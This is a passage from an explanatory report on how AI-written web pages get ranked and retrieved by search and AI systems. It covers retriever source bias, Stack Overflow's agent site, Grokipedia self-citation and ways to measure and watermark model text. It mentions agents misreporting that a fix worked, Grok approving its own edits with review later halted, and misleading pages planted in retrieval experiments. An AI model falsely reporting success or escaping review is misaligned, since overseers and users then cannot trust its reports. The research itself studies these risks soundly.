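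The main advantage of a ban on model-written text is that it could stop all ten without the moderator knowing anything about backups. But the moderator has to judge whether a model wrote the text, and this is difficult because a short answer about a setting contains few clues and detectors rarely catch text that a humanizer has reworded. A ban also protects only the site that adopts it. If Stack Overflow deletes a user's answer, the user can still post it on a blog, where Google will treat it like any other page.

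Wikipedia's sourcing rule may prevent more errors than its ban does, because editors can check a claim without knowing who wrote it. An editor who wanted to add the zero setting to an article about Tarn would need a reliable source, and an anonymous blog is unlikely to count as one. But somebody has to read the source. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains new Wikipedia editors, describes in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* how its staff checked whether new editors' citations were real. It has warned that chatbot text often fails verification, meaning the cited source doesn't support the sentence. The sourcing rule also fails if a respectable publication has already repeated the model's mistake, because an editor could then cite a real source that supports the false claim.

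There is a good case for Google's more permissive approach. Much AI-assisted text is accurate, and the share is growing. Stack Overflow's moderators wrote their ban in response to the first version of ChatGPT, about half of whose answers to Stack Overflow questions contained errors in a test that Liu cites. Models have become far better at programming since then, so the same ban now throws away many more correct answers. (Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model Grok writes, takes the opposite course to Wikipedia and depends on the model being right.)

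Bans also hurt some people who follow them, because detectors make mistakes. Suppose a model wrote 36 of every 1,000 answers on a site, the share that Ma and colleagues detected. Suppose also that a detector catches all 36 and wrongly flags 1.5% of the human answers, about the rate Graphite found for articles. About 14 of the 50 answers it flagged would be human, which is more than a quarter. On Stack Overflow, someone falsely accused can lose the right to post.

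The reason for a ban remains even as models improve, however. If a model is right 95% of the time, people who paste its text will still spread the same wrong answers in the other 5% of cases. DevClass mentions that Stack Overflow also bans AI answers because anyone who wants one can easily get it elsewhere. This applies even more strongly to an agent. An agent that searches Stack Overflow because it isn't sure of its own answer gains nothing from finding that answer there under someone else's name.

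### A site where agents publish for agents

On June 10, 2026, while its main site still banned AI text, Stack Overflow (2026) announced the beta of a second site for such text, Stack Overflow for Agents. The company says an agent may take 20 minutes to fix a bug and then lose what it learned when the session ends, so millions of agents keep rediscovering the same fixes. On the new site, an agent first searches for a known solution. If it finds none and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post for other agents to use.

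This is a retrieval loop by design, and the company has tried to put checks into it. Each agent posts under a human's Stack Overflow account, and its record affects that person's reputation. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* (2026) reports that a person must review and approve a post before publication. According to the company, this check is an instruction that tells the agent to show the draft to its human first. The most general type of post, the "Blueprint", describes a reusable design, and the company warns that "one bad Blueprint can mislead every agent building that kind of thing".

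The most important check comes after publication, when agents that try a solution report whether it worked as written, worked with changes or did not work. These reports count for more than votes. In principle, this is better than a rule about origin or quality because it tests whether the advice is true. *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* (Velosa, 2026) reports that existing users voted the announcement down to minus 48 on Stack Overflow's discussion forum and that all 12 replies were critical.

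Velosa's more serious objection is that an agent can believe it has succeeded when it hasn't. In the Tarn case, an agent could set keep_days to 0, see that the program accepted the value, and report that the advice worked as written, but Tarn would not delete the backups until that night. Ten instances of the same model could do the same on ten servers, and by the evening the post would have ten confirmations.

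## How search systems rank model-written pages

An agent usually reads only the first few search results, so a wrong page must rank highly to mislead it. In laboratory tests, several common ranking methods put AI-generated text above human-written text with the same meaning, but in Google's live results, AI-written articles tend to rank below human-written ones. These findings are compatible because the tests compare texts that differ mainly in wording, while Google ranks pages that also differ in age, content and reputation.

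### Three ways to rank a page

The oldest of the three methods matches keywords. BM25, the standard version, adds up a score for each query word on a page. A word counts for more if few pages contain it, and each repetition on the same page adds less than the one before. BM25 also adjusts for length, so that a long page doesn't rank higher just because it contains more words. For the query "keep Tarn backups forever", BM25 favors the blog post over the manual, which may not contain "forever".

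Ranking by embeddings can find the manual anyway. An embedding is a list of numbers, often 768 of them, that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system computes an embedding for each page in advance, computes another for the query, and scores each page by how well the two match:

s(q, d) = h(q) · h(d)

Here h(q) and h(d) are the embeddings of the query and the page, and the dot means multiplying them number by number and adding the results. Researchers call a program that ranks this way a neural retriever. Developers usually build one by taking a small language model such as BERT and fine-tuning it, or training it further, on queries paired with passages that people marked as relevant. The most widely used set of such pairs is Microsoft's MS MARCO.

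A language model can also rank pages by reading them together with the query. This takes far more computing, so a system typically uses a less demanding method to pick out perhaps a hundred candidates and has the model rank only those. A model used this way is called a re-ranker.

### The evidence for source bias

Source bias is the tendency of a search system to rank AI-generated text above human text of similar meaning. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) named it in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They took two human-written collections, 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers (SciFact) and 109,739 Wikipedia documents (NQ320K), and had Llama 2 rewrite every document with no further instruction. Human readers compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was which, and judged the two versions equally relevant to the query in nearly all pairs.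 The researchers then mixed the originals and rewrites and tested how different systems ranked them.

On the scientific abstracts, a neural retriever called ANCE put a relevant AI version first for 24.7% of queries and a relevant human original first for 15.3%. Dai and colleagues express such gaps as a relative difference:

Relative Δ = (H − L) / (½(H + L)) × 100%

H is the score for human text and L is the score for AI text, so a negative value means that AI text ranks higher. The value for ANCE is −47%. All four neural retrievers had negative values on both collections, from −7% to −52%. BM25 ranked human text higher on both, with values of +24% and +17%. But when the re-ranker monoT5 reordered BM25's top 100 abstracts, the AI version came first twice as often as the original (39.7% against 19.7%).

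BM25's preference for human text depends on who writes the query. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 rewrite eight collections of documents and GPT-4 rewrite the queries. BM25 and three other keyword methods favored human documents when humans had written the queries, and AI documents when GPT-4 had rephrased them. Keyword methods favor pages that share words with the query, and different models use some of the same vocabulary. This matters for agents because they write their own queries. The query and the page don't have to come from the same model, since GPT-4's queries matched Llama 3's pages.

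### Whether predictable wording is the cause

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, attribute source bias to the low perplexity of model-written text, the same predictability that some AI detectors measure. A retriever that has learned to score predictable text higher will rank AI text higher, even without direct information about who wrote it.

In the first test, Llama 2 rewrote documents at several temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Rewrites made at lower temperatures were more predictable, meaning they had lower perplexity, and the retrieval model ANCE gave them higher scores. The correlation between perplexity and score was below −0.8 in all three collections tested.

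Rewriting might also have changed the meaning a little, which could produce the same correlation. To get around this, Wang and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that changes the suspected cause but affects the outcome in no other way. Their instrument is the document's source, S, which is 1 for AI text and 0 for human text. They ran two regressions in sequence:

P = β₁S + error

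R = β₂P̂ + error

P is the document's perplexity, P̂ is the perplexity that the first regression predicts from the source, and R is the retriever's score. β₂ is the estimated effect of perplexity on the score. Across six retrievers and three collections, 16 of the 18 estimates were negative, as the theory predicts, and 10 were statistically significant. Wang and colleagues call the effect relatively weak, but they note that even a small difference in scores can change which page ranks first.

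The weak point is the assumption that source affects the score only through perplexity. Because the source, S, is either AI or human, β₂, the estimated effect of perplexity on score, equals the gap in average score between AI and human text divided by the gap in average perplexity. If AI text scores higher because it is tidier or more specific, the regression will still attribute the whole difference to perplexity.

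They also offer a mathematical reason why retrievers might reward predictability. BERT learned language by guessing missing words, and developers then fine-tuned it to match queries with documents. Let L₁ be the error on the guessing task, L₂ the error on the matching task, and d the document's embedding. Under some simplifying assumptions,

∂L₂/∂d = K ⊙ ∂L₁/∂d

where K contains only positive numbers and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Any small change to the embedding that makes the text easier to predict therefore also makes it look more relevant. One of the assumptions is that fine-tuning leaves the network's original word-guessing ability intact. If the argument holds, better retrievers should also be more biased, because both their accuracy and their bias come from skill at modeling language.

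Wang and colleagues used their estimate to correct the rankings by subtracting β₂P from each document's score. This usually reduced the bias and sometimes reversed it. On one collection, ANCE's bias went from −21% to +35%. The correction is usable, but it isn't strong evidence about the cause of the bias, since subtracting any quantity that is reliably different in AI text would also move AI text down.

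### How fine-tuning changes the ranking

Dai and colleagues tested four neural retrievers, all fine-tuned on MS MARCO. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) therefore asked whether the bias existed before fine-tuning. They chose four retrievers that work reasonably well without any human relevance labels, and measured the bias on Dai and colleagues' two collections before and after different kinds of fine-tuning. The table gives the relative difference for the top result, and negative numbers again mean that AI text ranks higher. For the last two columns, they fine-tuned each retriever on the collection they tested it on, using either the human originals or Llama 2's rewrites.

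| Retriever and collection | Before fine-tuning | After MS MARCO | After human originals | After AI rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
| Contriever, NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| E5, SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
| E5, NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, SciFact | −11.3 | −75.9 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
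| AugTriever TQGen+, NQ320K | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever All, SciFact | +8.4 | −71.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 |
| AugTriever All, NQ320K | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the retrievers do not lean in a common direction, which is good evidence that neural retrievers are not inherently biased toward AI text. After fine-tuning on MS MARCO, seven of the eight values are negative, meaning they favor AI text. But in three of the eight cases the retriever had leaned further toward AI text before fine-tuning, so Xion and Nejdl's claim that MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings toward AI text is too strong. Some of the values are also based on very few queries. After fine-tuning on MS MARCO, AugTriever TQGen+ was so inaccurate on SciFact that it put a relevant human abstract first for about 9 of the 300 queries and a relevant AI abstract first for about 20.

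The shift was clearest in Contriever, which favored human text on both collections at first and AI text on both after fine-tuning on MS MARCO. When Xion and Nejdl fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text instead, it favored human text after training on the human originals (+96.4) and AI text after training on the AI rewrites (−49.7). They warn that this could create its own feedback loop, because new retrievers trained on a web full of AI text may rank such text even higher.

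The researchers also tested the perplexity theory by checking how often the retriever gave a higher score to whichever version in each pair was more predictable to its own network. Chance would give 50%. For Contriever on SciFact, the rate was 42.2% in one training state and 46.1% after MS MARCO, so the retriever favored the less predictable version slightly more often than not. The predictability measurement may have been noisy because it attached BERT's original word-guessing layer to a network that had since changed, but a strong effect of perplexity should still have shown up.

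In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 13 retrievers and 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on human relevance labels favored AI text in all 70 combinations, though the difference was not statistically significant in nine of them. General-purpose embedding models and retrievers trained without labels gave mixed results, so a search system that uses one of these may not have the bias.

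In this explanation, perplexity plays a small role. In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant are more predictable than the rest of the collection and use slightly rarer words. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns the typical style of a relevant passage will also score AI text higher. But across 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, the correlation between perplexity and score was only −0.02 to −0.03, so the retrievers must have learned mostly something else.

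Huang, Bi and colleagues found that rewriting a text with a model moves its embedding, on average, in much the same direction as going from an irrelevant passage to a relevant one. Removing the part of each embedding that lies along this direction reduced the bias toward model-written text to between 10% and 67% of its original size, depending on the retriever. The correction worked on text from Llama 2 and from a newer model, Qwen3.

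In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) report that the passages people labeled relevant tend to be comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics. People often never judged niche, fragmentary or highly technical passages. Retrievers trained on these labels have more trouble finding such passages, even when they are the right answer. BM25 has the same problem to a lesser degree. A chatbot's blog post about Tarn is the sort of self-contained summary these labels favor, while the manual's entry for keep_days is fragmentary and technical.

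Larger language models may not share the bias. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports that a language model judging relevance showed no strong preference for AI-rewritten MS MARCO passages. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), however, researchers changed only the dates on passages, and all seven models they used for re-ranking moved passages with newer dates up, shifting the average year of the top ten by as much as 4.8 years. Nearly all AI text is recent, so this preference would give it an advantage over older human pages, whatever its style.

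### When AI pages take over the results

Rewriting tests show which of two equivalent texts ranks higher, but most AI pages are not rewrites of a single human page. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) tested something closer to what content farms do. They used Google to collect ten web pages for each of 1,000 MS MARCO questions, then added one AI-generated page per question in each of 20 rounds. By the end, 20 of the 30 pages for each question were AI-generated.

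The experiment used two kinds of AI page, both written by OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano. For the optimized pages, the model combined several of the original pages into one article and added distinctive keywords, as a search marketer might. For the misleading pages, it wrote an engaging article without seeing the originals, then replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, checked all the pages against the known answers. It rated 67% of the optimized pages correct, compared with 52% of the original web pages and 38% of the misleading ones.

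Yu and colleagues tracked the share of AI-written pages among all available pages (the pool contamination rate), the top ten results (the exposure contamination rate), and the pages that the answering model cited (the citation contamination rate). GPT-5-nano wrote the answers, and the two rankers were GPT-5-nano and BM25.

| Pages added | Ranker | Exposure at 50% pool | Exposure at 67% pool | Citations at 67% pool | Answer accuracy, start to end |
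|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | BM25 | 68% | 81% | 87% | 68.2% to 67.7% |
| Optimized | GPT-5-nano | 76% | 80% | 82% | 68.4% to 70.2% |
| Misleading | BM25 | 24% | 19% | 0.5% | 68.2% to 65.6% |
| Misleading | GPT-5-nano | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0% | 68.4% to 67.9% |

If pages had been ranked at random, the optimized pages' share of the results would have matched their share of the pool. Both rankers gave them a larger share. This isn't source bias in Dai and colleagues' sense, because the optimized pages were also more accurate and contained more of the right keywords, which a ranker should reward. The answering model then cited these pages even more often than their share of the results would predict. The same model had written them, but *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own text over other models' text.

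The misleading pages did worse than random even under BM25, perhaps because they lacked keywords from the original pages. GPT-5-nano kept almost all of them out of the top ten. This is reassuring about deliberate falsehoods, but it is little evidence about a model's unintentional errors. A model can often detect a planted error because its weights contain the right answer. In the Tarn case, its weights produce the wrong answer, so it would treat the page with the zero as correct and might treat the manual as wrong.

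### What stable accuracy can hide

With the optimized pages, accuracy stayed between about 68% and 71% while the sources changed almost completely, so someone monitoring only accuracy would miss the problem. The ten results were separate web pages at the start, but by the end about eight were one model's recombinations of those same pages and added no new evidence.

Losing independent sources makes agreement less informative. Suppose an agent reads three pages, each with an 80% chance of being right. If three people wrote them independently, all three will be wrong only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so the agent can be fairly confident when they agree. If all three repeat the same model's answer, they will always agree, and all three will be wrong 20% of the time.

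An agent that follows the majority would be right about 90% of the time with the independent pages and 80% with the copies. Accuracy might therefore fall as sources lose their independence, but in Yu and colleagues' experiment, the optimized pages were more accurate than the pages they displaced, which may have made up for the loss. Their questions also had fixed answers. If a fact changed and one of the ten original sites corrected it, twenty articles based on the old version would still be in the index.

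Yu and colleagues did not let errors build up from round to round, because the optimized pages always drew on the original ten rather than on earlier answers. An older paper, *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), did let errors build up, in the first simulation of the whole loop. Its name comes from a theory in communications research that people who think they hold a minority view stop expressing it.

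One ten-round simulation used five language models, including GPT-3.5 and a version of Llama 2, and 200 questions from each of four standard question sets. First, each model answered every question without search results, and the researchers added the answers to a collection of human-written documents. In later rounds, the models answered using search results from the growing collection, and the researchers added those answers too.

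The first five AI answers per question were enough to change the search results. AI text filled 81% to 86% of the top five places with a neural retriever called BGE and 20% to 58% with BM25, depending on the question set. These texts answered the exact questions the researchers searched for, so relevance probably explains much of their high ranking.

After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because each question gained five AI texts per round and so had about 50 by then, enough to fill all 50 places. On the real web, few questions attract that many pages written specifically to answer them.

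The models' overall accuracy hardly changed over the ten rounds, but the share of questions with a correct answer anywhere in the top five texts fell by about 20%. By the tenth round, nearly all of the top five texts were correct when the models answered correctly, and almost none were when they answered incorrectly. In the early rounds, models that got a question wrong had often been given a correct human-written document, but copies of the wrong answer later pushed that document down the list. After that, fewer than 1% of answers switched between right and wrong in a given round.

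The mechanism requires only that models repeat a wrong answer and the ranker keeps it near the top. It doesn't depend on how often a model is wrong, so it could still occur with current models, even though they would make fewer mistakes than Chen and colleagues' models, which are now several generations old.

### How AI articles rank in Google

The largest measurement of live rankings, however, found relatively few AI-generated articles. For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, the marketing firm Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025 and ran the English-language articles among them through Surfer's AI detector. The detector classified 14% of the articles as mostly AI-generated, and 7% of those in the top position. By Graphite's count, AI was writing about half of all new articles at the time.

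The true shares may be even lower, because Surfer's detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles in Graphite's tests and missed only 0.6% of AI ones. The correction used earlier for web pages lowers the 14% to about 10% and the 7% to about 3%. As with the other detectors, these error rates don't cover mixed text, and Graphite did not try to count articles that a person had heavily edited.

Comparing 14% with one half exaggerates how badly AI articles do, because the one-half figure covers newly published articles, while Google's results also include articles from before ChatGPT, nearly all written by humans. Graphite therefore ran a second test. For each search term whose results included both kinds, it picked one AI article and one human article at random and compared their positions. The human articles ranked higher, by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance. This test controls for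 topic but not for an article's age or its site's reputation.

Reputation could account for much of the gap. Google ranks pages partly by how other sites link to them, and Visokay and colleagues found that AI text was more than twice as common on the least central sites as on the most central ones. Google could therefore rank AI articles lower without detecting how they were written. A laboratory retriever has only the text to rank by, so nothing offsets any advantage the wording gives. We can't tell from Google's results whether its system also has a source bias that these other factors outweigh.

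AI systems that search the web may cite AI-generated articles somewhat more than Google does. In the same study, 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and the answer engine Perplexity were mostly AI-generated. Druck and Smith's figures for ChatGPT in 2026 are about twice as high, but they used a different detector and also counted pages that mix human and AI text, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much the share has risen.

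Averages over thousands of popular search terms are also weak evidence about searches for a program like Tarn. Google can rank a well-known site above a chatbot's blog post only if a well-known site covers the question. If the alternatives are a few forum threads and a manual that uses different words from the search, Google has few signals of reputation to tell the pages apart, and their wording probably counts for more. The same is true when an agent searches a company's internal documents, which usually have few links between them to show which ones people trust.

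## How often AI systems retrieve text their own model wrote

Several research groups have measured how often AI systems cite AI-written pages, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often a system in everyday use reads pages written by its own model. Existing audits of AI text as a whole give an upper limit for that figure. For one large site, Grokipedia, it is publicly known which model wrote the pages.

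### AI-written pages among the citations

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment that real users had asked AI search tools. The four systems cited 26,266 web addresses, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram's detector classified about 16% of those pages as AI-generated.

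The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure is probably too low because it divides 765 flagged pages by all 10,453 pages that ChatGPT cited, including those whose text the researchers couldn't extract. If extraction failed as often for ChatGPT as it did overall, about 10% of the readable pages it cited were flagged. Pangram also missed about 31% of a test set of 105 articles from news sites that journalists had identified as AI-written.

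The flagged pages came from 1,754 sites, two thirds of which had only one flagged page. Pangram flagged every cited page from some sites, including all 62 from iere.org and all 41 from biologyinsights.com, but only 15 of the 1,180 from Wikipedia. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged pages by hand and found none that disclosed that AI had written it, so readers would have had little chance of noticing.

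Druck and Smith's figures for ChatGPT, 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June, are several times higher. Most of the gap probably comes from the questions. About five in six of Druck and Smith's questions asked ChatGPT to compare things such as products, brands or restaurants, and marketers publish many articles on those subjects. In June, the AI share was 45.8% for these questions and 27.5% for more general ones, such as how to improve one's personal branding. For questions about health or climate policy, AI systems can draw on government and academic sites, which were among the most cited in the other audit.

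The two teams also counted differently. Druck and Smith used GPTZero and counted mixed pages, while Allaham and Diakopoulos left out the 283 pages that Pangram labeled "Possibly AI". Neither figure is a general rate for ChatGPT, because a person who mostly asks which laptop to buy will get far more AI-written sources than one who asks about vaccines.

The rate may also have changed since June. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, reports that government health, research and regulator sites rose in ChatGPT's US citation rankings while explainer sites fell. AI text is much rarer on government sites than on commercial ones, so the shift should lower the AI share. Southern also reports that ChatGPT gave most of its answers to free, logged-out users without searching the web. Those answers can't pick up errors from the web, though they can still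 repeat the model's own.

### Google's AI Overviews

*Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's AI Overviews on subjects where bad advice can do serious harm, such as health and money. The summaries cited AI-written pages more often than human-written pages, even after the researchers controlled for the pages' rank in the search results. Most of the difference came from pages that did not appear in those results.

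One of the paper's four authors, Jonathan Gillham, founded Originality.ai, a company that sells an AI detector and so benefits when people worry about AI text. Lambert's *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated*, on the company's website, describes a very similar study of 29,000 queries. The company's detector classified 10.4% of the cited pages as AI-generated and 74.4% as human-written, and could not classify the rest. Just over half of the cited pages were not among the top 100 search results for the query. The detector classified 12.8% of those pages as AI-generated, compared with 7.7% of the cited pages that ranked in the top 100.

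Google presumably runs additional searches before it writes a summary, so a page that would never reach the first screen of results for the user's own query can still be a source for the summary. This makes the relatively low rankings of AI articles in Google's results somewhat less reassuring.

*AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing*, by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, reports a much higher figure for the same product, with 87.8% of cited pages at least AI-assisted. That includes pages written mostly by a person, which may contain none of a model's own claims. For the retrieval loop, I would put more weight on the 10.4% figure, although it will miss some human articles that are based on a chatbot's answer.

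### Other models reading Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles that its model Grok had written. The site's landing page now gives a total of more than 6 million, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). Readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides whether to accept them.

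Grok also suggests changes to its own articles. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) describes a Tow Center for Digital Journalism analysis that found Grok had come to submit more than three quarters of all suggestions. Grok accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people, so it did not noticeably favor its own. But having the same model review its own suggestions does little to catch errors that the model makes consistently.

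Even that check later stopped. DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 articles and found no decision on any suggestion after late April 2026. About 480 articles with archived copies from before and after that date had not changed. In August, a system that retrieved Grokipedia's article on SpaceX would have received a version that still didn't mention that the company had gone public in June, although several users had submitted the correction.

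Other companies' AI systems retrieve Grokipedia articles. In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, Law (2026) counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers and 24.9 million of Wikipedia. Most of the Grokipedia citations came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had 70 times as many citations as Grokipedia, but about 1,600 times as much traffic from search engines. Relative to its human readership, Grokipedia therefore has far more influence on AI systems than Wikipedia does.

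Grokipedia's share of all citations is small, though estimates disagree. Ahrefs found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 ChatGPT answers to 13.6 million prompts, or about 1.9% of them, according to figures that The Verge collected in January 2026 and Storyboard18 relays. The marketing platform Profound put it at 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's citations per day, as techyes' *Ai chatbots citing grokipedia* reports. If an answer has about 15 citations, Ahrefs' figure equals roughly 0.13% of citations, still several times higher than Profound's. The two companies track different sets of prompts, and Ahrefs' set may include more of the questions that an encyclopedia answers.

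The British newspaper the Guardian tested which questions led ChatGPT to cite Grokipedia. Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk's Grokipedia as source, tests reveal* reports that GPT-5.2 cited it nine times in response to more than a dozen questions. The questions included ones about salaries in Iran's Basij paramilitary force and about Richard Evans, a historian who testified against the Holocaust denier David Irving. Free Press Journal's *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* adds that the model did not cite Grokipedia on widely covered controversies, such as the January 6 insurrection. A dozen questions can't establish a rate, but the pattern is what one would expect. An AI-written encyclopedia competes with hundreds of good pages on a widely covered subject, but it may be one of very few pages in English on the pay of an Iranian militia, much as the blog post is for Tarn.

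ChatGPT wasn't the only system affected. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia's content was also turning up in Claude's answers.

Grokipedia's visibility then seems to have dropped. The search-marketing agency Stan Ventures (2026) reports that Google moved many of Grokipedia's pages down the rankings in February and March 2026, and that citations in AI Overviews fell at almost the same time. The number of search terms for which Grokipedia ranked in the top three fell from a peak of 25,172 to 7,103. An agency's blog is not strong evidence, but if its account is right, a search engine can remove a large AI-written site from many AI answers with one change to its rankings. Removing a million blog posts on as many different sites would be much harder.

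### Grok reading Grok

In all these examples, one company's model reads text written by another company's model. When Grok reads Grokipedia, the writer and the reader belong to the same model family, although xAI may have updated Grok in between. A website can use a robots.txt file to state which crawlers may use its pages and for what purpose. PPC Land reports that Grokipedia's file at launch restricted other companies' AI crawlers but not xAI's own. Compliance is voluntary, and ChatGPT's citations of Grokipedia show that the file did not keep the articles out of other systems.

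Grok nevertheless seems to cite Grokipedia rarely. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Grok (June 2026)* (Law, 2026) ranks the sites that Grok cited across more than 1.9 million US queries. Reddit came first with 16.3% of the citations to the top fifty sites, and Wikipedia came eighth with 3.4%. Grokipedia is not on the list, and the fiftieth site had 0.3%, so Grok cited Grokipedia at most about a tenth as often as Wikipedia. Many of the listed sites are shops or review sites, so the queries probably leaned toward shopping, and Grok may cite its own encyclopedia more on other subjects.

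The social network X, where Grok answers users in public when they tag its account, came twelfth in the same ranking. Grok cited 142,842 different pages on X. Some of them may contain Grok's earlier replies, but the ranking doesn't separate those from posts by people.

Grokipedia's reference lists are direct evidence of the full retrieval loop in a real product, with Grok citing text written by the same model family. *What did Elon change?* (2025), a study based on a download of the encyclopedia's early version, found 232 citations of Grok's account on X and links to about a thousand conversations between users and Grok. The researchers call this "LLM auto-citogenesis", after "citogenesis", a joking term for the way a false claim can acquire a respectable source simply because people repeat it. In the linked conversations, someone asked Grok a question, the conversation got a public address,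 and Grok later used it as a reference for an encyclopedia article.

Law found an average of 68 external links in the references of a Grokipedia article. At that rate, the 885,000 articles at launch had about 60 million links, and about one in 50,000 of them led to text known to be Grok's. The researchers could identify these links only by their addresses, so their count would miss a link to a Grok answer that a blogger had published as an ordinary post.

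### An estimate for ChatGPT

For ChatGPT, one can make a rough estimate from the audits. Let f be the share of cited pages that any AI wrote, s the share of those that came from the reader's own model family, and n the number of pages that an answer cites. The probability that an answer cites at least one page from its own family is then

P = 1 − (1 − f × s)ⁿ

Allaham and Diakopoulos found that f was 7.3% for ChatGPT and that an answer cited 14.7 pages on average. Nobody has measured s. If s were one half, 3.65% of cited pages would come from OpenAI's models, and P would be 1 − 0.9635^14.7, or about 42%. The table gives P for other guesses for s, and with Druck and Smith's June figure in place of 7.3%.

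| Share of AI pages from the reader's own family (a guess) | P if 7.3% of cited pages are AI-written | P if 42.7% are |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 47% |
| 25% | 24% | 81% |
| 50% | 42% | 97% |

The estimates in the table range from 10% to 97% because they depend heavily on the kind of question and on a number that nobody knows. They apply only to answers that involve a search. Even 10% of those would be a lot for a system that answers as many questions as ChatGPT does.

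The formula also treats each source as an independent draw, which probably makes P too high. AI-written pages cluster by topic, so a search for the best air fryer returns many of them and a search about a federal agency returns few. In the same audit, they made up 8.6% of ChatGPT's sources on the environment and 4.7% on politics. If pages from the reader's own model family always appeared three at a time, with the same average number per answer, the 42% would fall to about 17%, but each affected answer would draw on three pages that seem to confirm one another.

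Text written by one version of a model is rarer than text written by the whole model family. A version of ChatGPT can read its own writing only if someone publishes the text and a search engine indexes it before OpenAI replaces that version. Much of the older AI text on the web must come from models that are no longer in use. The distinction between versions matters less if successive versions tend to make the same mistakes.

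Self-authored references must be even rarer, because a page counts as one only if it began as the model's answer to the same question. If one in twenty same-family pages were self-authored (another invented number), the 42% would fall to about 3%.

On some subjects the figure could be well above that. A search returns pages that match the question, so an article that began as the model's answer to that question is more likely to appear than a random page by the same model. Marketers also have a reason to ask a chatbot for the best products in their field and publish the result. Even a low rate could matter, because in Druck and Smith's simulations a single page written by the same model was often enough to make the answers converge.

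### How to measure it

AI developers are in the best position to replace these guesses with data, because they can keep records of both the answers their model gives and the pages their search tool fetches. Software could divide each text into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and store a short numerical fingerprint of each run. For a past answer A and a fetched page W, it would then calculate

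C = (number of runs that appear in both A and W) / (number of runs in A)

A value near 1 means the page contains nearly all of the answer. The developer would also need to know whether the page or the answer came first, since the model may have copied its answer from the page.

This method would find answers that users paste into forums. It would often miss an article that the model had expanded from an answer, as in Druck and Smith's experiments, because much of the wording would be different. To find such pages, the developer could compare embeddings and then have a model check the closest matches. The developer would still miss text from conversations that it had deleted or had promised a business customer not to keep. A company that releases its model's weights for anyone to run has no record of most of what the model writes.

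Unlike the audits, the records would also show which pages a system read but didn't cite. This matters most for agents. An agent that changes a setting on a server may never write an answer with citations, so an outsider can't see which page it relied on.

A watermark would make the search easier. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at every step, and the model slightly favors one half. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count how many tokens come from the favored half. If there are g of them in a text of n tokens, the test statistic is

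z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

In a text of 200 tokens with 130 from the favored half, z is about 4.2, and fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high by chance. In a 20-token answer with the same proportion (13 tokens), z is only about 1.3, and about one in eight unmarked texts would score that high. Watermarks are therefore more useful for articles than for a one-line answer about a backup setting. They also become harder to detect when a person or another model rewrites the text. Unlike an ordinary detector, a watermark shows whose model wrote the page. A company that gave each version of its model a separate key could also tell the versions apart.

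Outsiders don't have the records or the keys, but they could train a classifier to identify which model wrote a page. If its error rates are known, the estimated overall share can be corrected for its mistakes in the same way as for AI detectors. For example, a classifier might attribute 30% of the AI-written pages in ChatGPT's citations to OpenAI's models. If it recognizes 80% of OpenAI's pages and wrongly attributes 10% of the others to OpenAI, the real share is (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or about 29%. Running such a classifier on the 765 pages that Pangram flagged among ChatGPT's citations would give a first real value for s, at least for questions about politics, health and the environment.

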